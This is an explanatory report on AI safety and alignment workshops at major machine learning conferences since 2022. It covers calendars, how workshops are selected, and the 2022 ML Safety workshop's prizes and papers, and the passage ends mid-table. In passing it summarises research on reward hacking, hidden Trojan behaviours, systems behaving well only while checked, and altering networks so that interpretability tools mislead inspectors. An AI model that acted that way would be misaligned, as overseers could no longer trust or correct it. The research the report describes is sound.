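# Safety and alignment workshops and submission areas at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2022

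## What are workshops, main tracks and submission areas?

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three leading general conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. The names stand for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Conference on Learning Representations. Each meets once a year for about a week. Most of the week is devoted to the main track, which consists of peer-reviewed papers that the conference publishes in its proceedings. On the last days, volunteers run workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single subject with their own talks and posters and a lighter review process. Since 2022, a growing number of workshops have dealt with AI safety, roughly the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It is hard to judge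 whether these workshops changed what the main tracks publish without knowing how papers move between the two.

### The yearly calendar

ICLR meets in spring, ICML in summer and NeurIPS in December. In 2026, ICLR ran from 23 to 27 April, according to AI Scholar's *2026 The Fourteenth International Conference on Learning Representations*. ICML chose Seoul for its July meeting, and NeurIPS has split its meeting between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

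| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Meeting | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 25 January | 23–27 April | 26–27 April |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January | 30 April | 6–11 July | 10–11 July |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May | 24 September | 6–13 December (scheduled) | 11–13 December (scheduled) |

Authors can submit a paper rejected by one conference to the next within days. Those rejected by ICLR on 25 January had three days to submit to ICML, and those rejected by ICML on 30 April had six days to submit to NeurIPS. NeurIPS announced its decisions one day before papers were due for ICLR 2027. Abstracts are due some days before papers, so authors often register one while waiting for another conference's decision. ICLR's 2027 author guidelines expressly permit this, as long as the authors withdraw the submission if NeurIPS accepts the paper. A safety paper in one conference's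 proceedings may therefore have been rejected by another a few months earlier.

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of them (ICLR, 2026). Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an outside tally with a slightly higher submission total, lists 5,343 acceptances, or about 27 percent. ICML received 1,037 submissions in 2015, 12,107 in 2025 and 24,371 in 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. When submissions double in a year, as ICML's did, the number of safety papers could also double without their share of the field increasing.

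### Why a main-track paper counts for more

Careers in machine learning depend largely on main-track conference papers, whereas in most sciences they depend on journal articles. People who hire or promote machine learning researchers look for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR main-track papers on a CV. A workshop paper can show them that a student is active and has met the right people, but they give it little weight beyond that.

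The conferences make a similar distinction in their own rules. For 2027, ICLR lets each author submit at most one paper written by a team in which nobody has yet published at a major venue. Its list of major venues includes more than twenty conferences and journals but no workshops. ICML's stated criteria for 2026 required reviewers to be a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed conference or journal papers. Main-track papers therefore also help researchers qualify as reviewers, who influence what others publish. A subfield whose members published only at workshops would have few people qualified to review its own submissions.

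Workshops and main tracks differ formally in archival status. An archival paper is a finished publication, and its authors may not submit it again elsewhere. ICML's main-track papers are archival and appear in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues write in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival and stay out of the proceedings. They want workshops to be informal places to discuss work in progress and form communities. Non-archival status suits that purpose because authors can present unfinished results and still submit the work elsewhere.

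### How a workshop paper becomes a main-track paper

Suppose a doctoral student has a first result on how a language model, a program trained to produce text, behaves when nobody seems likely to check its answers. In late summer 2025 the student writes it up in four pages. That is an ordinary length for a workshop paper, and the non-archival short track of *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026* has the same limit. The student presents a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in December, learns from a visitor that the experiment lacks a control, and spends the next seven weeks running one.

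By 28 January the student has expanded the paper to eight pages, the ICML limit, and submits it. ICML normally forbids submissions of already published work, but its 2026 call for papers makes an exception for work presented "at workshops without published proceedings". If the paper is accepted, it will appear in the proceedings in July, and few people will cite the early draft from December.

The exception already existed in 2022, when the program chairs allowed authors to submit work from non-archival workshops in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers*, named workshops at NeurIPS and ICML as examples, and set a limit of nine pages. NeurIPS (2026) also instructs reviewers who recognize a submission from a workshop not to mention the earlier version in the review, because that could reveal who the authors are. Formally, a workshop appearance neither helps nor hurts a paper.

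Papers usually can't move from a main track to a workshop. Zamzmi and colleagues ask workshop organizers to exclude work already published at other machine-learning conferences, and anything from the same year's NeurIPS main track. But authors can submit to both at once. The organizers of *NeuroAI*, a 2024 workshop on neuroscience and AI, encouraged people to submit short versions of papers then under review for the NeurIPS main track.

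Workshop and conference deadlines can fall close together, which matters for judging what workshops achieve. In 2026 NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the date for workshop submissions, and ICLR's deadline fell on 25 September. A group could write the full paper first, cut it down to four pages for the workshop and have both versions under review within a month. If the short version appears in December and the long one at ICLR the following spring, it looks as though the workshop led to the publication, even though the group submitted the long version before the workshop met.

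### Topics in a call and areas on a form

Conference organizers name research topics in two places. The first is the call for papers, a public notice in which the program chairs invite submissions and list subjects they welcome, usually with the words "including but not limited to". ICLR's 2027 call, for instance, lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". Listing a topic invites papers on it but has little other effect. Authors could submit safety papers before any call mentioned safety.

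The other place is the submission form, where authors must choose a primary area for their paper. NeurIPS said in 2020 that authors picked one primary area and any number of secondary ones, which the program chairs used to find suitable reviewers. In Microsoft's conference software, reviewers also choose areas, the program computes how closely these match a paper's, and the chairs can use that score in automatic assignment.

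Conferences rarely match papers to reviewers by submission area alone. ICML also computes affinity scores, which estimate how close a submission is to a reviewer's past papers, and reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read. ICML instructs area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend accepting or rejecting it, to bid as well and to declare their expertise. A safety paper filed under reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) might therefore still reach a safety researcher.

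The choice of submission area now matters more at NeurIPS. In 2026 the conference aimed to give each area chair papers from a single subject area where possible, and to group area chairs who share a subject under the same senior area chair, so that people who know a subfield could apply one standard across it. Under this arrangement, choosing a safety area partly determines which papers a submission competes with.

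Areas also make it easy to count papers, but authors choose the area themselves and pick only one, so a count misses safety work filed elsewhere. The labels are also broad. ICLR's 2026 form had a single area for "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", which put a method for keeping users' data private in the same group as a study of deceptive models.

### AI safety, alignment and trustworthy machine learning

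AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential early paper, focused on accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". It sorted five research problems by cause. A system with the wrong objective may cause side effects or exploit flaws in how it is scored, which researchers call reward hacking. If the right objective is impractical to check often, people need ways to supervise the system with little feedback. A system may also do damage while it is still learning, either by exploring dangerous actions or by meeting conditions unlike those of its training. The list omits deliberate misuse, which most researchers would now include.

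Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers have not settled whose intentions count, which matters in practice because a model that does exactly what a fraudster asks is aligned only with its user. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) refers to the interests of a system's operators. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2017) starts with users and other stakeholders, then considers the values of society at large. *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* (Perry, 2017) describes alignment as a part of AI safety that had so far been discussed among technical researchers, and argues that the problem affects nearly every part of human life.

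Trustworthy machine learning is an umbrella term for robustness (working properly on unusual or hostile inputs), privacy, fairness, interpretability (understanding why a model gives the output it does) and, increasingly, safety. ICML uses the term as a topic heading and adds reliability and causality.

The boundaries between these terms are disputed. For example, the speakers at *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 ICML tutorial, counted fairness as part of safety when a system picks up historical bias from its data, because they saw the system as optimizing a poor proxy for what people wanted. A researcher worried about human extinction might agree but still object that the two problems need quite different work. Security is also hard to separate from safety. Chen, Xie and colleagues, in the 2021 ICLR workshop *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, used "safety" for constraints that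 a system must satisfy, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians.

One early workshop accepted anywhere from five to 35 safety papers, depending on how broadly safety is defined. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, sorted the 35 papers that she and her fellow organizers had accepted for a workshop on safe machine learning. Five concerned long-term safety or value alignment. The other 30 concerned present-day systems, and 14 of those were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

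A narrower definition is better for counting papers, because a paper on altered images may contribute nothing to alignment even if the mathematics is similar. According to Krakovna, panelists at the workshop warned that a solution to a near-term problem might not transfer to a long-term one, even where the problems look alike. There is still a reasonable case for the broad definition, since the panelists also thought that better interpretability would help with every safety problem and that reward hacking resembles an adversarial attack on the scoring function.

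### Safety workshops before 2022

Researchers were running workshops on these subjects at all three conferences well before 2022. On 23 June 2016, ICML hosted Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild in New York. Its six organizers came from Stanford, Oregon State, Cambridge and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the long-run dangers of advanced AI. In *CfP*, the emailed call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well in the past would still do so on new or hostile inputs, and gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. The organizers presented their subject as reliability, a familiar idea in engineering, and did not use the word "safety" in the call.

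The workshop moved to NIPS that December, and by then the organizers were writing about safety. In the abstract on NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* page, they ask how to build autonomous systems safely once human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which counted 29 papers at the meeting, said it co-sponsored the event because such workshops embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. According to a survey of the same conference on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, this workshop covered long-term problems, while two other events kept to near-term ones. The series returned to ICML in 2017 with much the same themes, as ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* page shows.

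NIPS hosted a workshop named for alignment, Aligned Artificial Intelligence, on 9 December 2017. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked for papers on learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality and knowledge of machines and their users. The talks included Goodfellow's *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* and Leike's *Learning Reward Functions* (2017).

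ICLR followed in 2019, when it first hosted workshops on particular topics. Around 100 people attended SafeML, the workshop whose 35 papers Krakovna sorted. She and the other organizers wanted to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. They divided the subject into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling what it does), a scheme that covered fairness and privacy as well as reward hacking. In 2020, NeurIPS added "AI Safety" to the subject areas on its submission form.

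Many of the same people were involved throughout. Jacob Steinhardt helped organize both 2016 workshops and the one in 2017, and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, two organizers of the first workshop, wrote the 2016 alignment paper with Yudkowsky and Patrick LaVictoire. Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped organize workshops in 2016 and 2017 and spoke at SafeML, where David Krueger, another 2017 organizer, presented a paper.

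## What did the 2022 NeurIPS workshop on ML safety set out to do?

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety met online on 9 December 2022. Its organizers invited papers on four broad subjects, some already widely studied, and offered $100,000 in prizes. Half of the money was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The workshop let people already worried about that risk present their work at a leading conference, and the prizes encouraged others to write about it.

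The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that the researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded, lists the workshop among its past projects. It was one of 15 workshops, out of 63 that year, that NeurIPS ran online (NeurIPS, 2022). David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer hosted a separate in-person ML safety social at the conference venue. NeurIPS (2022) described the social as a chance for people to meet authors whose papers they had read.

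### Was it the first to discuss existential risk?

The organizers wrote in their announcement that, to their knowledge, no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference had emphasized and explicitly discussed existential risks. Researchers had been discussing the long-run dangers of AI at these conferences since 2016, so the claim depends on the words "emphasized" and "explicitly".

The closest precedent is the 2017 alignment workshop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in its abstract that solving the alignment problem well would become crucial as AI capabilities developed. But they introduced the problem by comparing it to misaligned incentives among people, and did not mention extinction or permanent catastrophe.

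The organizers of the 2019 workshop on safe machine learning came close too. In the abstract on ICLR's website, they wrote that they expected many existing problems to get worse as systems became more advanced, since a more capable system would, for example, find cleverer ways to pursue a badly specified objective. Two of the five long-term papers that Krakovna summarized from that meeting dealt with disasters, though on a very small scale. Vanessa Kosoy described a learning algorithm that leaves some decisions to an outside adviser to avoid traps, which are situations where an agent's losses keep mounting. Kenton and colleagues tested how well agents avoid catastrophes in simple, unfamiliar grid worlds.

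*The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) describes a meeting held nine months before the NeurIPS workshop that covered both short-term and long-term safety. Its organizers included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. AAAI is a general artificial intelligence conference, so this meeting does not contradict the NeurIPS organizers' claim as they worded it.

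The claim therefore looks right about what earlier organizers wrote in their invitations. It is harder to check against what people said at the workshops, since a speaker in 2017 could have talked about extinction without mentioning it in the abstract. The clearest change in 2022 was that the organizers named existential risk in the invitation and paid authors to write about it.

### The four headings

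The organizers took their headings from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda by two academics at Berkeley, one researcher at Google and one at OpenAI. One of the academics, Jacob Steinhardt, had helped run the workshops of 2016 and 2017.

| Heading | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Make systems withstand attackers and unusual situations | Resisting inputs that someone has altered to cause errors |
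| Monitoring | Detect misuse, undesirable behavior and unexpected functions | Interpretability, anomaly detection, finding hidden Trojans |
| Alignment | Build models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify | Preventing unintended subgoals, keeping systems open to correction |
| Systemic safety | Use machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle and deploy AI | Cyberdefense, tools for better judgment, cooperation between AI systems |

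Many machine learning researchers were already working on topics in this table. Robustness to altered images and anomaly detection (recognizing inputs unlike a model's training data) had been active research areas for years. Researchers could submit papers on either without having a view on human extinction.

Hendrycks wrote in a summary for Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #167* (2021) that the agenda paper was meant to make the case for safety to the wider machine learning community. He also started a newsletter on safety research for the same readers, and wrote in ML Safety Newsletter's *MLSN #3* that he wanted it to be "palatable" to them.

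The panelists also came from the mainstream of the field. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li, known for work on anomaly detection; Bo Li, who studies attacks on models; and Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how robots can learn what people want.

The organizers explained why they thought such work bears on existential risk, and their reasons are clearest for monitoring. They suggested that interpretability might help people understand the goals of an advanced system. Anomaly detection had already proved useful for catching proxy gaming (also called reward hacking). A model containing a Trojan, a hidden behavior that appears only under particular conditions, will pass ordinary tests. An advanced system that behaved well only while people were checking it would pose much the same problem.

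NeurIPS 2022 also hosted a $50,000 competition to detect Trojans in neural networks. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, its central question was how hard it is to detect functions designed to stay hidden.

Broad headings can fill a safety workshop with papers that do little for the problem its organizers care about most. This had happened at the 2019 workshop, where many of the accepted papers were about adversarial examples because so many of the submissions were. Panelists there had warned that such work may not carry over to long-term problems. A defense that stops a classifier from mistaking one animal for another may be useless against a system that deliberately misleads its supervisors.

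The 2022 headings covered a broad range of technical methods but were more selective about harms than those of 2019. The 2019 headings included fairness and privacy. The 2022 organizers named neither in their announcement, and added systemic safety, which includes protecting computer networks and helping institutions make better decisions.

### The $100,000 in prizes

The organizers set aside $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that discussed existential risk from AI. To win some of the existential-risk money, authors had to explain adequately how their work related to such risks and engage with existing arguments for them or with strategies for reducing them.

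The ML Safety Newsletter, which gave 30 September as the submission deadline, described this prize more broadly, as one for papers that discussed how they related to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks". Including "catastrophic" makes a practical difference, because an author who has found a better way to protect a power grid from hackers can easily connect the work to a catastrophe but would find it much harder to connect it to the end of humanity.

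Authors who had never written such an analysis could consult *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had released in June, about three months before the deadline. They complained that AI research lacked a systematic discussion of how to manage unlikely but extreme risks, including speculative ones. Their guide begins with hazard analysis and systems safety, which engineers use to make large industrial processes safer. It then covers how to influence the safety of future systems and how to balance safety with capabilities. That balance matters for such a prize because a researcher can describe almost any improvement in a model's accuracy as a gain in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted authors to ask whether their work improved safety relative to capabilities.

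The existential-risk prize was a cheap way to get researchers to discuss existential risk in their papers. A new research project takes months and may cost more than the whole $50,000 prize fund, but someone who had already finished a robustness paper could add a discussion of existential risk in a few days and compete for a share of the money. To write it, they would have to read some of the arguments, which probably mattered more to the organizers than the added pages.

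But because of the money, the number of papers with such an analysis would be a poor measure of how many researchers had come to worry about extinction. A researcher can lay out an argument competently without believing it, and the organizers did not require belief. Even a skeptic who took the arguments seriously and answered them might have qualified under the announcement's wording, although the newsletter's wording about reducing risk suits supporters better.

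### What the authors submitted

NeurIPS's planning sheet for its 2022 workshops shows that the ML safety workshop's organizers took submissions through Microsoft's conference software, while many other workshops used OpenReview. Microsoft's system does not publish submissions, so outsiders cannot count the rejected papers.

*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, summarizes 15 accepted papers. By the organizers' definitions, five fit best under alignment, five under monitoring and four under robustness. The last proposed a formula for predicting how models improve with scale, which could help with forecasting but does not belong under any one heading. None was mainly about systemic safety. The nearest was a robustness paper that tested whether malware developers could fool language models that detect malware. These proportions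 are only a rough guide to the whole program, because the newsletter's writers, who were safety researchers themselves, chose the papers they found most interesting.

Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won a best-paper award for a paper on side effects, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. A reinforcement learning agent tries to earn as much reward as it can, so a delivery robot rewarded only for parcels has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way. A designer can add a penalty for changing the surroundings, but every useful action changes something, and a robot with too heavy a penalty may learn to stay where it is. The Oxford group based the penalty on a measure of distance between the state the agent leaves its environment in and the state it would ideally have left alone. In their experiments, the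 agents avoided side effects and still completed their tasks.

Another workshop paper by Skalse and Abate examined what rewards can express. Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that any goal can be written as a single number for the agent to maximize. Skalse and Abate disproved this with counterexamples, including the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A reward depends on what the agent does and where it goes, while this instruction is about what the agent could still do, even if it never goes back. They called such goals modal tasks, after the branch of logic that deals with possibility and necessity. If some safety requirements have this form, designers who rely entirely on rewards cannot state them properly.

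A third accepted paper tested debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges, in the hope that it is easier to spot a flaw in an argument than to find the answer alone. The researchers gave people arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, but the arguments did not help them answer more accurately. The newsletter's writers thought this "puts cold water" on debate as a strategy. That seems a little strong for one experiment on one kind of question, but the null result is useful to anyone planning to rely on the method.

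The workshop also accepted an early study in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining its internal parts. ML Safety Newsletter's *MLSN #8* describes the study, which examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs one narrow task. Given a sentence such as "After Ana and Ben arrived, Ben handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Ana". The researchers traced this behavior to a circuit, a small group of components that work together. Some of these components, which they called "name mover heads", copy the right name into the output. The result covers a tiny part of what the model can do, but such a detailed explanation of something a real language model had learned by itself was still unusual.

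Another team showed that such explanations can mislead. Researchers often use feature visualization, which produces pictures of what a part of a network responds to. The team found that someone could alter a network so that the pictures no longer revealed what the network was doing. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* pointed out that this otherwise ordinary result about a tool's reliability might become important if an advanced system tried to deceive the people inspecting it. Authors entering for the existential-risk prize were asked to make this kind of connection.

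### Workshops with other names

Three other workshops in 2022 invited much of the same technical work, with different reasons for wanting it.

The twelve organizers of ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* workshop, including Bo Li, began with systems that were already making decisions about people, such as programs that screen job applications or advise on release before trial. They were concerned that models discriminate against marginalized groups, leak private training data and make predictions that nobody can justify. They mentioned misuse of large models such as GPT-3, but not existential risk. The workshop's website lists societal impact as one of four review criteria, along with relevance, novelty and the quality of methods and experiments (ICLR, 2022). The workshop accepted 28 papers.

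Some of those papers would have suited the NeurIPS workshop equally well. Jiachen Sun and colleagues presented a benchmark of 15 common kinds of corruption in three-dimensional scans, which fits the workshop's robustness heading. Leading models did much worse on the corrupted scans than on clean data. Yiqiao Liao and Parinaz Naghizadeh studied what happens to fairness rules when a model learns from past decisions that wrongly judged people from a disadvantaged group. Their paper does not clearly fit any of the four headings, unless alignment includes every way a system can learn a bad objective.

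In July 2022, the AdvML Frontiers workshop, *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning*, took place at ICML in Baltimore and accepted 53 papers. Its organizers defined their field by a technique, tricking models with deceptive inputs, which they saw as a way to improve robustness, fairness and explanations. Like the NeurIPS organizers, they also wanted people to consider the distant future. Alongside full papers of up to six pages, they invited two-page "Blue Sky Ideas" on long-term challenges, and accepted seven. These had little to do with long-term risk from AI. One was about teamwork among agents when an adversary is present, and another was called *Easy Batch Normalization*, after a standard step in training neural networks. The ICML organizers let authors decide what counted as a long-term idea about adversarial machine learning, whereas the NeurIPS organizers named the long-term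 problem and offered money for work on it.

Some of the work presented in Baltimore did address safety. Eric Mitchell and colleagues presented a paper on making models that are hard to adapt for harmful purposes. Krueger, who helped host the safety social at NeurIPS later that year, co-authored a paper on robustness to unfamiliar attacks. The best-paper award went to a study of how well models perform when the people they judge change their behavior in response, as loan applicants might.

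The workshop on Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning met online on the same day as the safety workshop. Its organizers acknowledged that some of their topics overlapped with those of adversarial robustness workshops, but argued that those workshops lacked a central theme of social responsibility and did not aim to directly address machine learning's societal problems (TSRML, 2022). They too distinguished their workshop mainly by its purpose, and a paper on defending models against attack could have gone to either their workshop or the safety workshop.

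In its instructions to authors, TSRML (2022) recommended papers of up to six pages and treated accepted work as non-archival. It also allowed authors to submit the same paper to other workshops, so its rules allowed a paper to go to both. Adding up the papers from several workshops in a year may therefore count some of them twice.

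## How many safety workshops were accepted, and how were they chosen?

In 2023, NeurIPS and ICML together hosted one workshop whose main subject was safety, alignment or the inner workings of models. They hosted nine in 2024 and accepted nine in 2026, while their total number of workshops grew from 85 to 145. Safety's share of workshops therefore rose in 2024 but lost much of that gain by 2026. By a looser count, based on words in titles, the share is still rising. Neither count directly measures interest in safety, because the conferences have far fewer rooms than proposals, and the people who choose workshops try not to accept too many on one subject.

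### From proposal to decision

Organizers apply with a short document, which NeurIPS limited from 2022 to 2024 to three pages about the workshop and two about the organizers. In 2022 NeurIPS asked for a list of speakers showing who had already agreed, an attendance estimate and a tagline of up to 140 characters. In its 2024 call for proposals, ICML also asked about similar events at ICML and NeurIPS in the previous year or two, even if other people had run them, so anyone proposing another safety workshop had to mention the recent ones.

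Volunteer reviewers then assess the proposals. Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* that NeurIPS recruited 127 reviewers that year and that every proposal received at least three reviews. In 2026 the conference invited 1,021 people to recruit 353 reviewers, and it promised only two reviews per proposal.

In 2026 NeurIPS asked reviewers to consider a workshop proposal's fit with the conference, likely impact, originality and clarity, as well as the quality of its organizers and speakers, its diversity and its logistics. A proposal on an important subject can therefore lose to one with better speakers. Lin and colleagues list common weaknesses in proposals, including relying too heavily on a series' earlier editions, unconfirmed speakers, too little time for discussion and a subject that is too broad.

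After reviewers give their opinions, the workshop chairs, a small group of researchers whom the conference appoints for the year, make the final selection. They try to balance research areas, and theory with applications, so some areas are harder to get into than others. NeurIPS had many strong proposals on reinforcement learning in 2022. In 2024 it had many on large language models, and Salim, Han and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that they could not accept all the strong ones. Since most safety research now concerns language models, a safety proposal may have to compete in the most crowded area.

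ICLR's chairs also try to avoid repetition. Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues (2022) said in *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* that they had tried to avoid workshops with very similar or narrow topics. In 2025, reviewers first checked proposals against six firm requirements, such as a plan for managing conflicts of interest and a place in the program for contributed papers. The chairs then compared the best proposals on eight softer criteria. Sui, Alquier and colleagues wrote in *Workshops at ICLR 2025* that one aim was to keep the same speakers and organizers from appearing in several workshops. That could disadvantage a small field in which organizers all want to invite the same few people.

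The conferences also have rules against favoritism. NeurIPS's 2025 guidance bars chairs and reviewers from influencing the decision on a workshop if they work for the same organization as any of its organizers. For a large company, this applies to employees anywhere in the world. Reviewers also may not accept an invitation to speak at a workshop they reviewed.

### How two people chose ICML's 2026 workshops

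ICML's chairs for 2026, Gergely Neu and Courtney Paquette, received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. They used no outside reviewers. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* explains their selection process more candidly than most such announcements.

In the first phase, one of the two chairs read each proposal and looked for reasons to reject it. A proposal could be rejected just for an incomplete list of confirmed speakers, an impractical schedule, an organizing team with unclear roles, or a failure to explain why the subject would interest people at ICML. About 70 proposals passed this phase, and the chairs were confident that all of them would have made great workshops.

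They still had to reject more than a third of these. They grouped the remaining proposals by subject, compared similar ones, reread everything and discussed the results in several video calls. They write that some decisions were subjective and reflected "our personal taste as scientists". They also had to choose between groups that had run a workshop before and new groups proposing the same topic, and their choice varied from case to case.

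Suppose two groups had proposed workshops on supervising AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. If both had confirmed their speakers and planned the day well, both would probably have reached the shortlist. The chairs would then have compared them with each other and with other proposals about agents. The losing group's proposal might have been better than some that ICML accepted on less popular subjects.

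This makes it risky to infer much from a single rejection or acceptance. Two readers with similar taste could exclude a subject one year, and the next pair of chairs could bring it back. Counts over several conferences and years are more informative because different people made the choices.

Large organizing teams have become another concern. To protect quality, NeurIPS limited each workshop to eight organizers and each person to two proposals in 2026, and it found only five violations. The limit on organizers would have affected some earlier workshops on safety and trust. ICML lists 17 organizers for a 2024 workshop on trustworthy AI models and agents, and NeurIPS lists 18 for a 2025 workshop in Mexico City on responsible and trustworthy models. A long list of well-known organizers can make a proposal look stronger even if most of them do little of the work. The limit on proposals also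 makes it harder for one active group to propose a workshop on every aspect of its field.

### More proposals, and sometimes more rooms

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 valid | 102 | 22% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% |
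| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 valid | 40 | 30% |

NeurIPS accepted more than half of all workshop proposals in 2022, when the ML safety workshop applied. By 2026 it accepted fewer than one in four, because the number of proposals had more than quadrupled while the number of places had grown by about 60 percent.

Most of the changes in the number of accepted workshops have more to do with venue space than with research. Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues explain in *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024* that ICLR accepted 20 that year because it had 20 rooms in Vienna. The next year it moved to Singapore, held workshops on two days instead of one, and accepted 40, although proposals had risen by only 18 percent. For 2026, ICLR again set the number by the rooms available, in Rio de Janeiro.

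NeurIPS accepted slightly fewer workshops in 2024 than in 2022, even though proposals had nearly doubled. In 2026 it was able to accept 102 by spreading them over three cities, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. The acceptance rate ranged from 21.5 percent in Sydney to 25.4 percent in Paris, partly because the venues had different numbers of rooms. Organizers could state a preferred city, and all but a few got their first choice.

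Because the number of rooms varies so much, safety's share of the workshops is more informative than their number, as it is with papers.

### Two ways to count a safety workshop

The broad rule counts every workshop whose title contains some form of "safe", "align", "trust" or "interpret". Anyone can repeat this count and get the same answer, but it doesn't account for what the words mean in each title.

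The narrow rule counts a workshop if its main subject, judging by its title and any official description, is preventing harm from AI systems, aligning them with what people want, or understanding how trained models work inside. It excludes workshops that are only about security, privacy or fairness, and those that use interpretability mainly for medicine or natural science. This rule takes more judgement, so two careful people could disagree by one or two workshops per conference. It can include a workshop whose title contains none of the four words.

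The ICML 2026 list shows how the rules differ. Eight titles meet the broad rule and four workshops meet the narrow one.

| ICML 2026 workshop | Broad | Narrow | Reason for the narrow decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Studies how models work inside |
| Pluralistic Alignment | Yes | Yes | Aligning AI with people whose values differ |
| Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond | Yes | Yes | Safety of AI agents |
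| Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents | Yes | No | Mainly about how models combine simpler parts |
| The Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models | Yes | No | Mainly about what models retain from training data |
| Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts as Trustworthy? | Yes | No | Trust in general |
| Trustworthy AI for Good | Yes | No | Trust in general |
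| From Frames to Stories | Yes | No | Making long videos; its subtitle includes "Trustworthy" |
| Technical AI Governance Research | No | Yes | Tools for controlling and overseeing AI |

The last workshop is the clearest example of what a search for the four words would miss. According to ICML, it covers tools that help people govern AI, such as evaluations, safeguards and access controls. Much of that work is meant to prevent harm.

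NeurIPS accepted 13 workshops for 2026 that meet the broad rule, and five of them also meet the narrow one. Two of the five are about interpretability. The other three are a workshop on child safety in AI, a workshop on alignment between people and AI systems that affect each other, and the third edition of Agents in the Wild. The child safety workshop fits the definition of AI safety as preventing serious harm, though its inclusion may surprise some alignment researchers.

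The remaining eight are false positives. The most obvious is a workshop on secure and trustworthy quantum machine learning, which is about a different kind of computing. PALM is about giving AI systems a long-term memory that is "personalized" and "aligned". The workshop Can We Trust the Judge? is about evaluating language models reliably. The rest are about health, scientific discovery, the behavior of agents, trustworthy evaluation, and trustworthy AI for good causes.

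Earlier years also had false positives, workshops that used "align" in a different sense. ICML 2024 hosted Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists, which was about getting those two groups of researchers to talk to each other. ICLR 2025 had a workshop on representational alignment, which means comparing how people, animals and machines represent the world.

### Did safety's share rise?

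The shares below are calculated from the number of titles on each official list. NeurIPS announced 63 acceptances for 2022, but its list has 59 titles, not counting one cancelled workshop. ICML's 2026 list has 43 titles, one fewer than it announced.

| Conference | Titles | Broad rule | Share | Narrow rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 59 | 4 | 7% | 1 | 2% |
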